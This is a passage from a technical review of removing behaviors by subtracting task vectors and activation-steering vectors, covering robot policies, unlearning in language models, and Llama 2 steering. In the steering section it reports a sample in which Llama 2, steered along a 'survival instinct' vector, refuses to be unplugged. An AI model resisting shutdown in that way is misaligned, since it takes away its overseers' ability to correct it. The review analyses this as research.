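At a strength of 1, the results fell into three groups. The table's last column gives the controls' success after the edit as a share of their success before it.

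| Outcome | Skills subtracted | Target success after the edit | Control success kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target suppressed, controls partly kept | Open the middle drawer; put the wine bottle on the cabinet; open the top drawer and put the bowl inside; push the plate; put the cream cheese in the bowl | 0% to 15% | 44% to 65% |
| Target resistant | Put the bowl on the stove; turn on the stove; put the bowl on the cabinet | 100%; 100%; 30% | 44%; 37%; 10% |
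| Everything collapsed | Put the bowl on the plate; put the wine bottle on the rack | 0% | 0% |

The groups depend partly on the cutoffs Wang and colleagues chose. They required controls to average at least 40% success, and the middle-drawer edit barely qualified, at 43.9%.

The strangest result is that some skills resisted removal. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove did nothing to that skill but cut the success rate of the other nine by more than half. At a strength of 1.1, three control skills had fallen to 0% and the robot still put the bowl on the stove every time. Wang and colleagues suspect that this vector doesn't align with how the multitask policy stores the skill.

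However, the outcome doesn't seem to depend only on the skill. In $\pi_{0.5}$, a larger policy that generates movements differently, both stove skills fell to 0% when subtracted. Subtracting "put the bowl on the plate", which had wiped out everything in the main policy, left that test's three controls at 68% success on average. Results also varied between training runs with identical settings. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer vector three times, and subtracting it at a strength of 1 left drawer success at 0%, 70% and 5%.

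The suppression depended on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same size reduced success on the middle drawer only from 100% to 75%, but it also reduced success on the top drawer from 95% to 40%. By contrast, random vectors hardly affected GPT-2 Large. Changes this large evidently harm the robot policy whatever their direction, so some of the damage to the controls may come from size alone. The suppression also held when the instruction was reworded. Under each of three paraphrases, the original policy opened the middle drawer in at least 80% of runs, and the edited policy never opened it.

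### How much should be subtracted?

For each of the five suppressible skills, Wang and colleagues used 20 starting positions to choose the smallest strength that brought the target to 0%, then tested the edited policy on 20 new positions.

| Target | Strength | Target success | Control success kept, on average | Success of the worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
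| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer, bowl inside | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The suppression carried over to the new positions, although 20 failures in 20 runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The controls kept 52% of their success on average, and every edit badly damaged at least one control. All five edits would have looked completely successful if only the target had been measured.

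Removing a behavior completely can damage other skills much more than removing most of it. At a strength of 1, the cream cheese skill still succeeded 15% of the time and the controls kept 64% of their success. Reducing the cream cheese skill to zero took a strength of 1.25, which left the controls at 4%.

Ilharco and colleagues chose how strongly to subtract by capping the damage to the control, and did not require the target to reach zero. This explains some of the contrast between the two studies, but a cap wouldn't have made the robot edits work. At the largest tested strength that kept three other skills at 95% or more on average, the policy still put the wine bottle on the cabinet in 75% of runs and completed the top-drawer task in 85%.

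At a strength of 1.5, every skill failed, including the resistant ones. The edit had moved the weights so far from any trained model that the policy could no longer do anything, so the zeros for the resistant skills reflect general damage. If only the target skill were measured, it would look as if resistant skills just needed a stronger subtraction.

Wang and colleagues also compared negation with training-based methods on the middle drawer. Every method brought the target to 0%. Plain gradient ascent also brought all nine controls to 0%, while negation left them at 73.9% on average. Combining gradient ascent on the drawer skill with ordinary training on the others left the controls at 88.3%, and retraining a policy from the start without the drawer skill left them at 95.6%. Once the task vector exists, negation needs no further data or training, and it took less than a second. But the comparison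 covers only the drawer, the target on which negation had done the least damage.

### Subtracting several skills at once

Developers often want to remove more than one behavior, and the obvious method is to add the task vectors and subtract the sum. When $k$ vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, their sum is about $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as one of them, so Wang and colleagues used a strength of $1/\sqrt{k}$ to keep the total change about the same size.

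Subtracting several skills at once worked badly. With two skills subtracted, both targets fell to 0% success, but the remaining skills averaged only 10%. With three or more, every skill fell to 0%. Subtracting one skill and then another, each at full strength, was no better. The skill of putting the bowl on the stove stayed at 100% after the middle-drawer skill was removed, but fell to 0% once the wine bottle vector was also subtracted.

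They then tried two versions of projection. One removed the part of each vector that it shared with the vectors of the skills to be kept, and the other removed the part that the two targets' vectors shared with each other. At a strength of 1, success rates for both targets and the control still fell to 0%. At 0.5, the control stayed at 100%, but the targets still succeeded in 15% to 40% of runs.

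Projection probably had little overlap to remove, because the ten task vectors were already almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011. Removing an overlap that small leaves a vector practically unchanged.

The low cosines also did not predict which edits would do damage. Across pairs of skills, the correlation between cosine and the drop in success on control tasks was −0.03. Average cosines were almost identical in four groups of robot tasks, at 0.013 to 0.014, but the damage varied widely. In one group, every task involved picking up an object and putting it in a basket. Subtraction suppressed three of the four target tasks in that group, but control tasks averaged only 5.8% success. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that skills interfere when they share movements.

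This may look like a contradiction of the theory that perpendicular task vectors leave each other's tasks alone, but the theory promises less than that. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) gives a bound on how much subtracting one vector can raise the loss on another task $j$:

$$L_j\,C\left(\tfrac{3}{2} + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest cosine between the vectors, $L_j$ is a constant for task $j$, and $C$ is small when fine-tuning changes the weights little. The bound is $1.5\,L_jC$ for perpendicular vectors and $2.5\,L_jC$ for parallel ones, so nearly all the protection comes from the small size of the weight change rather than the angle. The bound also applies to loss, which can stay low even when whole runs fail.

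Cosine can also miss an overlap that matters. Suppose one task vector makes a layer produce a certain output for one input, and another makes it produce the same output for a different input. The two vectors change different weights, so their cosine is zero, but both affect the same output. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, look for these shared output directions and subtract only the part of a vector that is unique to its task. They report 47% less toxicity on one benchmark, with general knowledge preserved. The result is encouraging for removing a single behavior, but it doesn't test the removal of several.

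Combined vectors can also partly cancel each other. *CATA* (2026), which deals with removal requests that arrive one after another, describes how knowledge removed by an earlier request can then come back after a later one.

### The same subtraction on memorized text

For language models, the nearest equivalent is unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training data. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books and fan-written encyclopedia pages about them. They then tried to remove some of the articles from the first model and the novels from the second, while keeping the rest. For comparison, they trained models without any of the material to be removed.

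The task vector is the change in the model's weights after further training on the unwanted text to the point of overfitting. This vector was then subtracted from the model's weights. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's output matches the original text or the correct answers.

| | News: unwanted text reproduced | News: unwanted facts recalled | News: other facts recalled | Books: unwanted text reproduced | Books: unwanted facts recalled | Books: other facts recalled |
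|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained without the unwanted text | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

By Lee and colleagues' own scores, subtracting task vectors had almost no effect on memorized text, although their introduction says the method was especially effective at removing it. After subtraction, the model could still recite the Harry Potter books nearly perfectly. The formula in the main text has a strength of 1 but an appendix lists 512, so it isn't clear whether another strength would have worked.

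In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the reverse problem, that subtraction removed too much. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and tried to make a model forget 1% of them. Most of the 30 weights that subtraction increased by the largest amounts moved in a direction that would also make the model worse on the authors it was supposed to remember.

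A difference in how the two teams built their vectors may explain this. Lee and colleagues measured the change from a model that had already learned the unwanted text. Further training on text it could already recite can't have taught it much, so the vector probably contained little of what they wanted to remove. Ilharco and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when subtraction worked less well on tasks CLIP was already good at. Cai and colleagues started from the original pre-trained model, so their vector contained everything involved in learning about the unwanted authors. The model also needs much of that for the other authors, such as the format of the questions and the style of the answers. Wang and colleagues built their robot vectors in the same way, and a vector for "open the drawer" measured from the base model presumably includes much about how to move the arm in general.

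To limit the damage, Cai and colleagues give each weight its own strength. They calculate how sensitive the loss on the unwanted data is to that weight ($g_f$) and how sensitive the loss on the data to be kept is ($g_r$), and multiply the weight's change by

$$w = \frac{|g_f|}{|g_f| + |g_r|}$$

If a weight matters three times as much for the unwanted data as for other data, the method applies 75% of the subtraction to that weight, and if it matters a third as much, 25%. In the reported results on TOFU and MUSE, this consistently improves on plain subtraction and in many cases beats training-based unlearning.

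### Does the behavior come back?

One way to tell suppression from removal is to retrain the edited model on the behavior and see how fast it returns. If the subtraction removed the behavior, relearning it should take about as long as learning it the first time.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on the middle-drawer skill. They retrained the edited policy, the base model and the intact multitask policy on it, and measured success during retraining.

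| Starting point | 0 steps | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never trained on the skill | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Multitask policy after subtraction | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Intact multitask policy | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the edited policy had almost recovered, while the base model still couldn't open the drawer. Wang and colleagues call this consistent with masking, meaning that the subtraction blocked the skill but left most of what the policy had learned in place. The edited policy's internal activations on the drawer task also remained similar to the intact policy's, with an average similarity score of 0.89, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling.

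Wang and colleagues are right not to claim more, because the test covers one skill and one training run, and the base model caught up by step 500. The base model is also an imperfect comparison because it apparently lacked the other nine skills too. The edited policy had trained on all of them, including one that begins by opening a different drawer, and this could have given it a head start even if nothing of the middle-drawer skill remained. A fairer baseline would have been the policy retrained without the middle-drawer skill, which they had trained for their comparison of methods but left out of this test.

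Language models also tend to relearn quickly. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent to lower a 6-billion-parameter model's score on unwanted material from 78.90 to 0, and retraining brought it back to 78.21. Four methods without retraining, including special prompts, failed to restore the score, so testing with prompts alone would not have shown how easily the material could return.

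Retraining can restore forgotten material even when the new data doesn't contain it. In small artificial tasks, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) removed two sets of information and retrained on one of them, which restored 73% to 93% of the original performance on the other. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning data can bring forgotten content back. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a model on MUSE after removing memorized news text with NPO, a training method that lowers the probability of unwanted text relative to the starting model. The text returned after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and movie reviews. An ordinary update could therefore undo an earlier removal without the developer intending it.

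Fast relearning doesn't prove that the information was never removed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have already learned about these authors, but its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess the answers. An unlearned model could improve in the same way and appear to have recovered the forgotten knowledge.

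Evidence from inside the models partly avoids this problem. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered forgotten information by shifting an unlearned model's activations, without retraining it, and concludes that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal. But the tests on the 6-billion-parameter model and on MUSE used gradient ascent and NPO. The drawer experiment is more direct evidence about negation, although it was done on a robot.

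### How far do the robot results apply to language models?

The percentages probably don't carry over to language models. A robot run either succeeds or fails, and one bad movement can ruin it, while a paragraph with one odd word is still readable. The robot policies are also much smaller than current language models. Wang and colleagues based their full set of results on one training run per skill, and the repeated drawer runs show how much relying on a single run can matter. For a chatbot answering short questions, the damage to controls may well be milder.

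The gap should be smaller for long tasks, because a language model also feeds its own output back in, one token at a time. When it writes a program or works through a series of commands, a single early mistake can make it fail, much as it does the robot. Even ordinary answers can suffer, as Llama 2's results suggest: its perplexity jumped when Liu and colleagues subtracted harmful answers.

The test design transfers to language models more easily than the numbers do. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the result for every control, including the worst, and measuring on cases not used to choose the edit's strength. For a language model, that would mean having it complete whole tasks after the edit, as well as checking its perplexity or multiple-choice scores.

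## How does subtracting an activation difference change behavior?

Subtraction can change a model's activations instead of its weights. One widely used method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues developed for the chat versions of Llama 2.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

CAA grew out of a simpler method called activation addition, which takes its direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives "Love" and "Hate" as an example. According to Panickssery and colleagues, activation addition didn't work consistently across behaviors or prompts, and its developers had tried it only on GPT-2 XL. CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, so incidental differences between the two prompts in any one pair mostly cancel. It works like this:

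1. Write a set of questions with two answer options, one of which shows the behavior. Make two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and one ending with the other letter. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions per behavior.
2. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at the answer letter.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first and average over all the questions. With $a_L$ for the activations at layer $L$, $N$ for the number of questions, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the two copies of a question, the steering vector is

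$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_q \left[ a_L(q^+) - a_L(q^-) \right]$$

4. Choose a layer. Add and subtract each layer's vector in turn on test questions, and keep the layer where the answers move most. This was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.
5. While the model writes its answer, add $m\,v$ to the residual stream at that layer, for every token after the user's prompt. A positive $m$ should produce more of the behavior and a negative $m$ less. Subtracting at a strength of 1 means setting $m = -1$.

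By the time the model reaches the answer letter, it has processed the question and both options, so its activations at that single letter can reflect what choosing it means, including whether the choice is sycophantic. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue writing after the letter of a sycophantic answer, it argued for that answer, even where it would normally have disagreed. They also plotted the activations and found that examples with and without a behavior started to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers.

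### Seven behaviors in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector on 50 questions they had not used to build it. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behavior. The table covers six of the seven behaviors and leaves out refusal, which is a safeguard. Corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, is also desirable, so a developer would want to add that vector rather than subtract it.

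| Behavior | 13B: subtracted | 13B: unchanged | 13B: added | 7B: subtracted | 7B: unchanged | 7B: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
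| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The survival instinct label seems to be backward. The system prompt meant to raise this score tells the model it is happy to be turned off, and the prompt raised the 13B model's score from 0.35 to 0.52. In a sample answer, the model accepted being unplugged when the vector was added and refused when it was subtracted. So a developer who subtracted this vector to make the model easier to shut down would probably make it harder to shut down.

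For sycophancy, the effect on multiple-choice scores carried over to ordinary text. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it a great idea with the vector added at a strength of 2, and advised against it with the vector subtracted. GPT-4 rated the model's free-text answers from 0 to 10 for each behavior. At a strength of 1, subtraction lowered the scores for sycophancy from 0.58 to 0.26, hallucination from 3.28 to 2.60 and preference for immediate rewards from 1.65 to 0.20. It raised the score for siding with other AIs from 0.26 to 0.58, although Panickssery and colleagues say that subtraction reduced every behavior they tested.

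Fine-tuning reduced the unwanted behaviors more than subtraction did on multiple-choice questions, but less in free text. Training the 7B model on non-sycophantic answers cut its multiple-choice sycophancy from 0.69 to 0.29, but its free-text score stayed at 0.58. Training against hallucination cut the multiple-choice score from 0.81 to 0.32, while the free-text score rose to 3.96. Panickssery and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so fine-tuning might have done better if they had.

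System prompts were a stronger baseline. A prompt against hallucination lowered the 13B model's hallucination score from 0.54 to 0.47, while subtraction lowered it to 0.42, with or without the prompt. For immediate rewards, the scores were 0.43 with the prompt, 0.44 with subtraction, and 0.41 with both.

Subtracting a behavior vector can also lower the probability a model gives to correct answers on unrelated questions. Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13B model 570 MMLU questions with two options each and measured the average probability of the correct option. The unchanged model scored 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. Guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector removed almost half of the model's margin over chance. Adding either vector gave 0.64. For six of the seven behaviors,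 the score was lower after subtraction than after addition, with refusal the exception. Because the scores are probabilities, the model may have become less confident without getting many more answers wrong. Even so, it is hard to agree with Panickssery and colleagues that steering had no significant effect on MMLU.

On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62. However, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a test of CAA on 36 datasets, cites several studies in which the effects of steering varied widely between behaviors and were sometimes counterproductive.

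### Why aren't adding and subtracting mirror images?

Adding and subtracting a vector shift the activations by the same amount in opposite directions, but the scores in the table don't change symmetrically. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector lowered the survival instinct score by 0.07, while adding it raised the score by 0.28. The sycophancy score fell in both cases.

Low starting scores probably don't fully explain why subtraction had a smaller effect than addition. A score of 0.35 has less room to fall than to rise, and softmax adds to this difference, because the same change in logits moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Converting each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for two answers is the gap between their logits, helps correct for this. On this scale, subtraction lowered the survival instinct score by 0.33 and addition raised it by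 1.15, about three and a half times as much. The correction is only approximate, since each score is an average over 50 questions.

Other rows of the table also show that low starting values explain little of the asymmetry in the 13B model. Preference for immediate rewards started at 0.49, with about as much room to rise as to fall, yet it rose by 0.17 and fell by only 0.05. Hallucination and corrigibility started above 0.5 and still rose about twice as far as they fell.

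Starting levels explain much more in the 7B model. The two behaviors that started near 0.3 moved further when their vectors were added, and the four that started above 0.6 moved further when theirs were subtracted. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that subtraction had the larger effect on a behavior that started high. They also found that steering in general had less effect on larger models.

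There can't be a general rule that subtraction is weaker than addition, because subtracting the vector for a trait is the same as adding the vector for its opposite. This follows from how a steering vector is defined, as the difference between two sets of examples. If the survival instinct label is backward, correcting it turns the weak subtraction into a weak addition.

General disruption may account for some of what remains, since a disrupted model choosing between two letters will probably drift toward 0.5. This would fit the sycophancy result, where adding and subtracting the vector both moved a score of 0.63 closer to 0.5. For behaviors that start below 0.5, the drift would also strengthen the effect of addition and weaken that of subtraction. Drift toward 0.5 can't explain the hallucination score, which rose from 0.54 to 0.78. Random vectors of the same length could test this idea.

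In free text, disruption should instead make subtraction look strong, because broken text rarely shows any particular behavior. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) used training gradients to find directions in the weights of Gemma-3 4B, then moved the weights both ways along each direction and counted behaviors in the output. The share of answers that began with yes, no, true or false started at 39%, fell as low as 0% and rose no higher than 51%. Numbered lists started at 58%, fell as low as 8% and rose no higher than 59%. Bulleted lists were easy to move both ways, from 33% to as low as 0% or as high as 94%.

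Rosser suggests that suppressing a behavior only requires disrupting one pathway, while amplifying it requires strengthening that pathway against many competing ones. That may be right, but the yes/no model also lost coherence at high strengths, and incoherent text seldom begins with "yes" or "no". Rosser thinks the rate of numbered lists may have reached its maximum, which is plausible because only about 60 of the 100 test questions invited one.

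*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) made a somewhat different comparison. On three commonsense tests, scaling up the parts of Llama 2's activations that mattered most for the task worked better than scaling down the parts that mattered least. On one test, scaling up raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%, while scaling down raised it to 71.6%. On another, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

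### Fixed subtraction and projection

CAA subtracts the same vector at every token after the prompt. Suppose that, along the direction of this vector, tokens that carry the trait sit at 4 and neutral tokens at 0, so the mean difference is 4. Subtracting 4 moves the tokens that carry the trait to 0, as intended, but it also moves the neutral tokens to −4, where the model may rarely or never have operated in training. This could be one reason subtraction lowered the MMLU scores, since most tokens in an exam question have little to do with sycophancy or hallucination.

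Projection avoids the problem by removing only what is there. If $d$ is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

The term $h \cdot d$ is the token's position on the axis. A token at 4 loses 4 and a token at 0 loses nothing, so both end at 0. The activation's components perpendicular to $d$ stay the same.

But projection assumes that a zero component along the trait's direction means the trait is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that this isn't guaranteed. Typical activations are often far from the zero vector, and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found non-zero averages in a range of open models.

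Suppose every token sits 2 higher, with the trait-bearing ones at 6 and the neutral ones at 2. The mean difference is still 4, so the steering vector is exactly the same as before and contains no hint of the change. Projection now sends everything to 0, which is 2 below where neutral text belongs. Even a perfectly neutral token gets pushed out of place. Marshall and colleagues correct this by adding back the average position of the neutral examples. With $\mu_0$ for their mean activation,

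$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + (\mu_0 \cdot d)\,d$$

This puts every token at 2. In a recurrent language model, plain projection produced nonsense, while corrected projection produced readable sentences.

| Operation | Trait-bearing token, starting at 6 | Neutral token, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4 from every token | 2 | −2 |
| Project to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Project to the neutral average | 2 | 2 |
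| Move every token to the overall average | 4 | 4 |
| Subtract 4 from trait-bearing tokens only | 2 | 2 |

The row about the overall average describes concept erasure, which aims to make it impossible for a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. A standard formula moves all tokens to the average of the whole dataset. In the example, that average is 4 if the two kinds are equally common, so erasure moves neutral tokens halfway toward the trait. Erasure suits a concept such as gender, where the goal is often for the model to ignore the difference. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Surgery* that it suits toxicity badly, because a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text than before.

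Singh and colleagues recommend the version in the last row. They proved that when only the trait-bearing activations may move, shifting them all by the mean difference is the smallest change, measured by squared distance, that brings their average to the neutral average. This supports CAA's choice of vector, but not its practice of applying the vector to every token. A selective shift also preserves differences among the trait-bearing tokens, since a token at 7 moves to 3 and a token at 5 to 1, whereas projection puts both in the same place. However, it requires detecting which text carries the trait, which selective steering methods try to do.

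### Turning a direction into a weight edit

Steering requires special code whenever the model runs. A developer who wants to distribute an ordinary model file would rather build the change into the weights, and for projection this is easy. Each layer adds an output $Wz$ to the residual stream, where $z$ is the layer's internal activation. Removing the part along $d$ gives

$$Wz - d\,(d^\top W z) = (W - d\,d^\top W)\,z$$

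so replacing $W$ with $W - d\,d^\top W$ has the same effect as projecting the layer's output every time. The developer has to do this for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, because any matrix left out could put the direction back. Multiplying $d\,d^\top W$ by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the direction without removing it.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, note that a weight matrix can't absorb a fixed subtraction in this way, because its output depends on its input. A bias term can absorb it, as in Xu and colleagues' equation, but Llama 2's layers have none, so a developer would have to add one. A bias would also act on the user's prompt, which CAA leaves alone. *WAQS* (2026) describes a way to build into the weights a shift whose size and direction depend on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* establishes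 only an approximate match between weight updates and activation shifts in general, and that match may not hold when the changes are large.

Projecting every layer's output treats all parts of the model alike, although a few of them may be responsible for most of the behavior. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector first to find those parts. They build a vector $v$ that points toward the wanted behavior and compare it with the average output of each attention head and each neuron. The cosine between the two, $g$, is positive if the component promotes the behavior and negative if it works against it. Each component's weights $W$ then change by

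$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top, \qquad \lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to a length of 1, and $\hat k$ is $W^\top v$ scaled the same way. The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control how many components change and by how much. For example, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, components with $g$ between −0.4 and 0.4 don't change. A component with $g = 0.45$ gets $\lambda = 0.5$, which strengthens its contribution to the behavior, and one with $g = -0.5$ gets $\lambda = -1$, which suppresses its effect against the behavior.

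Steer2Edit is closely related to projection. The projection edit $-d\,d^\top W$ is also a multiple of $\hat v\,\hat k^\top$, so the two methods change each component in the same pattern and differ in the size and sign of the change. Some of Steer2Edit's gains come from suppression. In Gemma-2 2B, the edits for truthfulness mostly had negative $\lambda$, so they weakened components that had favored false answers. Truthfulness generally required changes to only a few attention heads, while shortening the model's reasoning required small changes to neurons across many layers.

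Sun and colleagues compared their editing method, Steer2Edit, with steering at settings where both did equally well on control tests of mathematics, programming and commonsense. Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length. Safety here is the share of jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) that the model refuses.

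| Model and target | Target score, before → after | Average control score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, safety | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, safety | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, safety | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |

The drop in control score ranges from almost nothing in Qwen to about a third in the largest Llama. Ordinary steering at a strength of 1 left that Llama less safe than the edit did, at 78.9%, but kept its control score at 48.1%. The edited 7B Llama also refused slightly more harmless requests that sounded risky, 66.4% compared with 60.1%.

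Part of the drop in the control score may come from how the examples are labeled. For truthfulness, Sun and colleagues used one language model to sort answers into truthful and false ones, then had another model do the same. The two agreed on 84% of the answers. With the second model's labels, truthfulness improved slightly less, to 50.6%, but the control score rose to 66.3%, a little above the original.

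When Sun and colleagues spread the edit over all components instead of a few, Llama 3's truthfulness score rose to 57.95%, higher than with the real method, but its scores on all three controls fell to zero. The truthfulness test only measures whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one, and evidently a model that scores zero on the controls can still do that more than half the time.

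It also isn't clear how much of Steer2Edit's advantage comes from editing weights. Methods that steer selected parts of the activations also did better than CAA-style steering. One of them reached 77.2% safety on the 7B Llama with a control score of 30.2%, compared with Steer2Edit's 88.2% and 28.0%. Each method chose its own components, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the form of intervention.

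Later training might undo an edit to the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this with an edit that shortens answers. It uses the projection formula with a plus sign, which strengthens a direction for brevity instead of removing one. Across five models, the edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions then lengthened it to 68.6 tokens, so most of the effect survived on average. But the effect disappeared completely in SOLAR-10.7B, whose answers went from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 after the edit and back to 128.2 after fine-tuning.

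Fine-tuning reversed no more than 0.1% of the change in the direction's strength in any of the five models, so SOLAR must have returned to long answers for some other reason. Anyone who checked its weights would have found the edit intact and might have wrongly concluded that it still worked.

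## When does activation steering fail or make the text incoherent?

Panickssery and colleagues reported average scores over 50 questions, and an average can fall even when many individual scores rise. A vector that suppresses its target can also make the model write nonsense. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems in separate experiments.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at inputs one at a time. They applied CAA to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and to Qwen-1.5 14B on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about an assistant's personality or opinions. For each question they measured the gap

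$$g = \text{logit}(\text{answer with the trait}) - \text{logit}(\text{answer without it})$$

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the seven points. They call the slope of this line steerability. With a slope of 2, adding the vector once raises the gap by 2, and subtracting it once lowers the gap by 2. With a negative slope, subtracting the vector makes the trait more likely.

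Every dataset had some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the inputs did. The questions about immediate rewards split into two clusters that responded differently to the same vector. In some datasets with such a split, one whole cluster moved the wrong way, so subtracting the vector would reduce the behavior on one kind of question and increase it on another.

The answer format explains part of this. Tan and colleagues shuffled the answer letters so that the vector couldn't pick them up, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but steerability still depended on them. For example, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the matching answer was A. The format accounted for much of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but most of it remained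 unexplained on others.

The same datasets tended to steer well in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), although the models differ in size and training data. Steering failures therefore seem to come mostly from the behaviors, or from the questions written to capture them. Vectors that worked under the normal prompt also tended to work when Tan and colleagues added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They transferred somewhat less well when the instruction changed the model's own behavior a lot, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen).

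A single slope also combines the effects of adding and subtracting a vector. If adding the vector raised the gap by 2 per unit of strength and subtracting it did nothing, the fitted slope would be 1, the same as for a vector that moved the gap by 1 per unit in both directions. Llama 2 responded unevenly to addition and subtraction in Panickssery and colleagues' tests, so a good slope alone doesn't show that subtraction works.

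### Predicting which behaviors can be steered

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined whether the examples used to build a vector can help predict, before deployment, if it will fail. The study used 36 datasets and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

To measure how well the pairs of examples agree, Braun averaged the cosines between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector $v$. If all the differences have the same length $L$ and the average cosine is $c$, then

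$$\|v\| = c\,L$$

If the activation differences have an average cosine of 0.2 with the steering vector, which is their mean, the steering vector is only a fifth as long as a typical difference because the components pointing in other directions cancel out.

Braun also measured how well the two groups of examples separate along the steering vector. If the examples with the trait have mean position $\mu_+$ and standard deviation $\sigma_+$, and those without it have $\mu_-$ and $\sigma_-$, then

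$$\text{separation} = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Two groups whose means are 4 apart hardly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 1 (separation 4), but overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 4 (separation 1).

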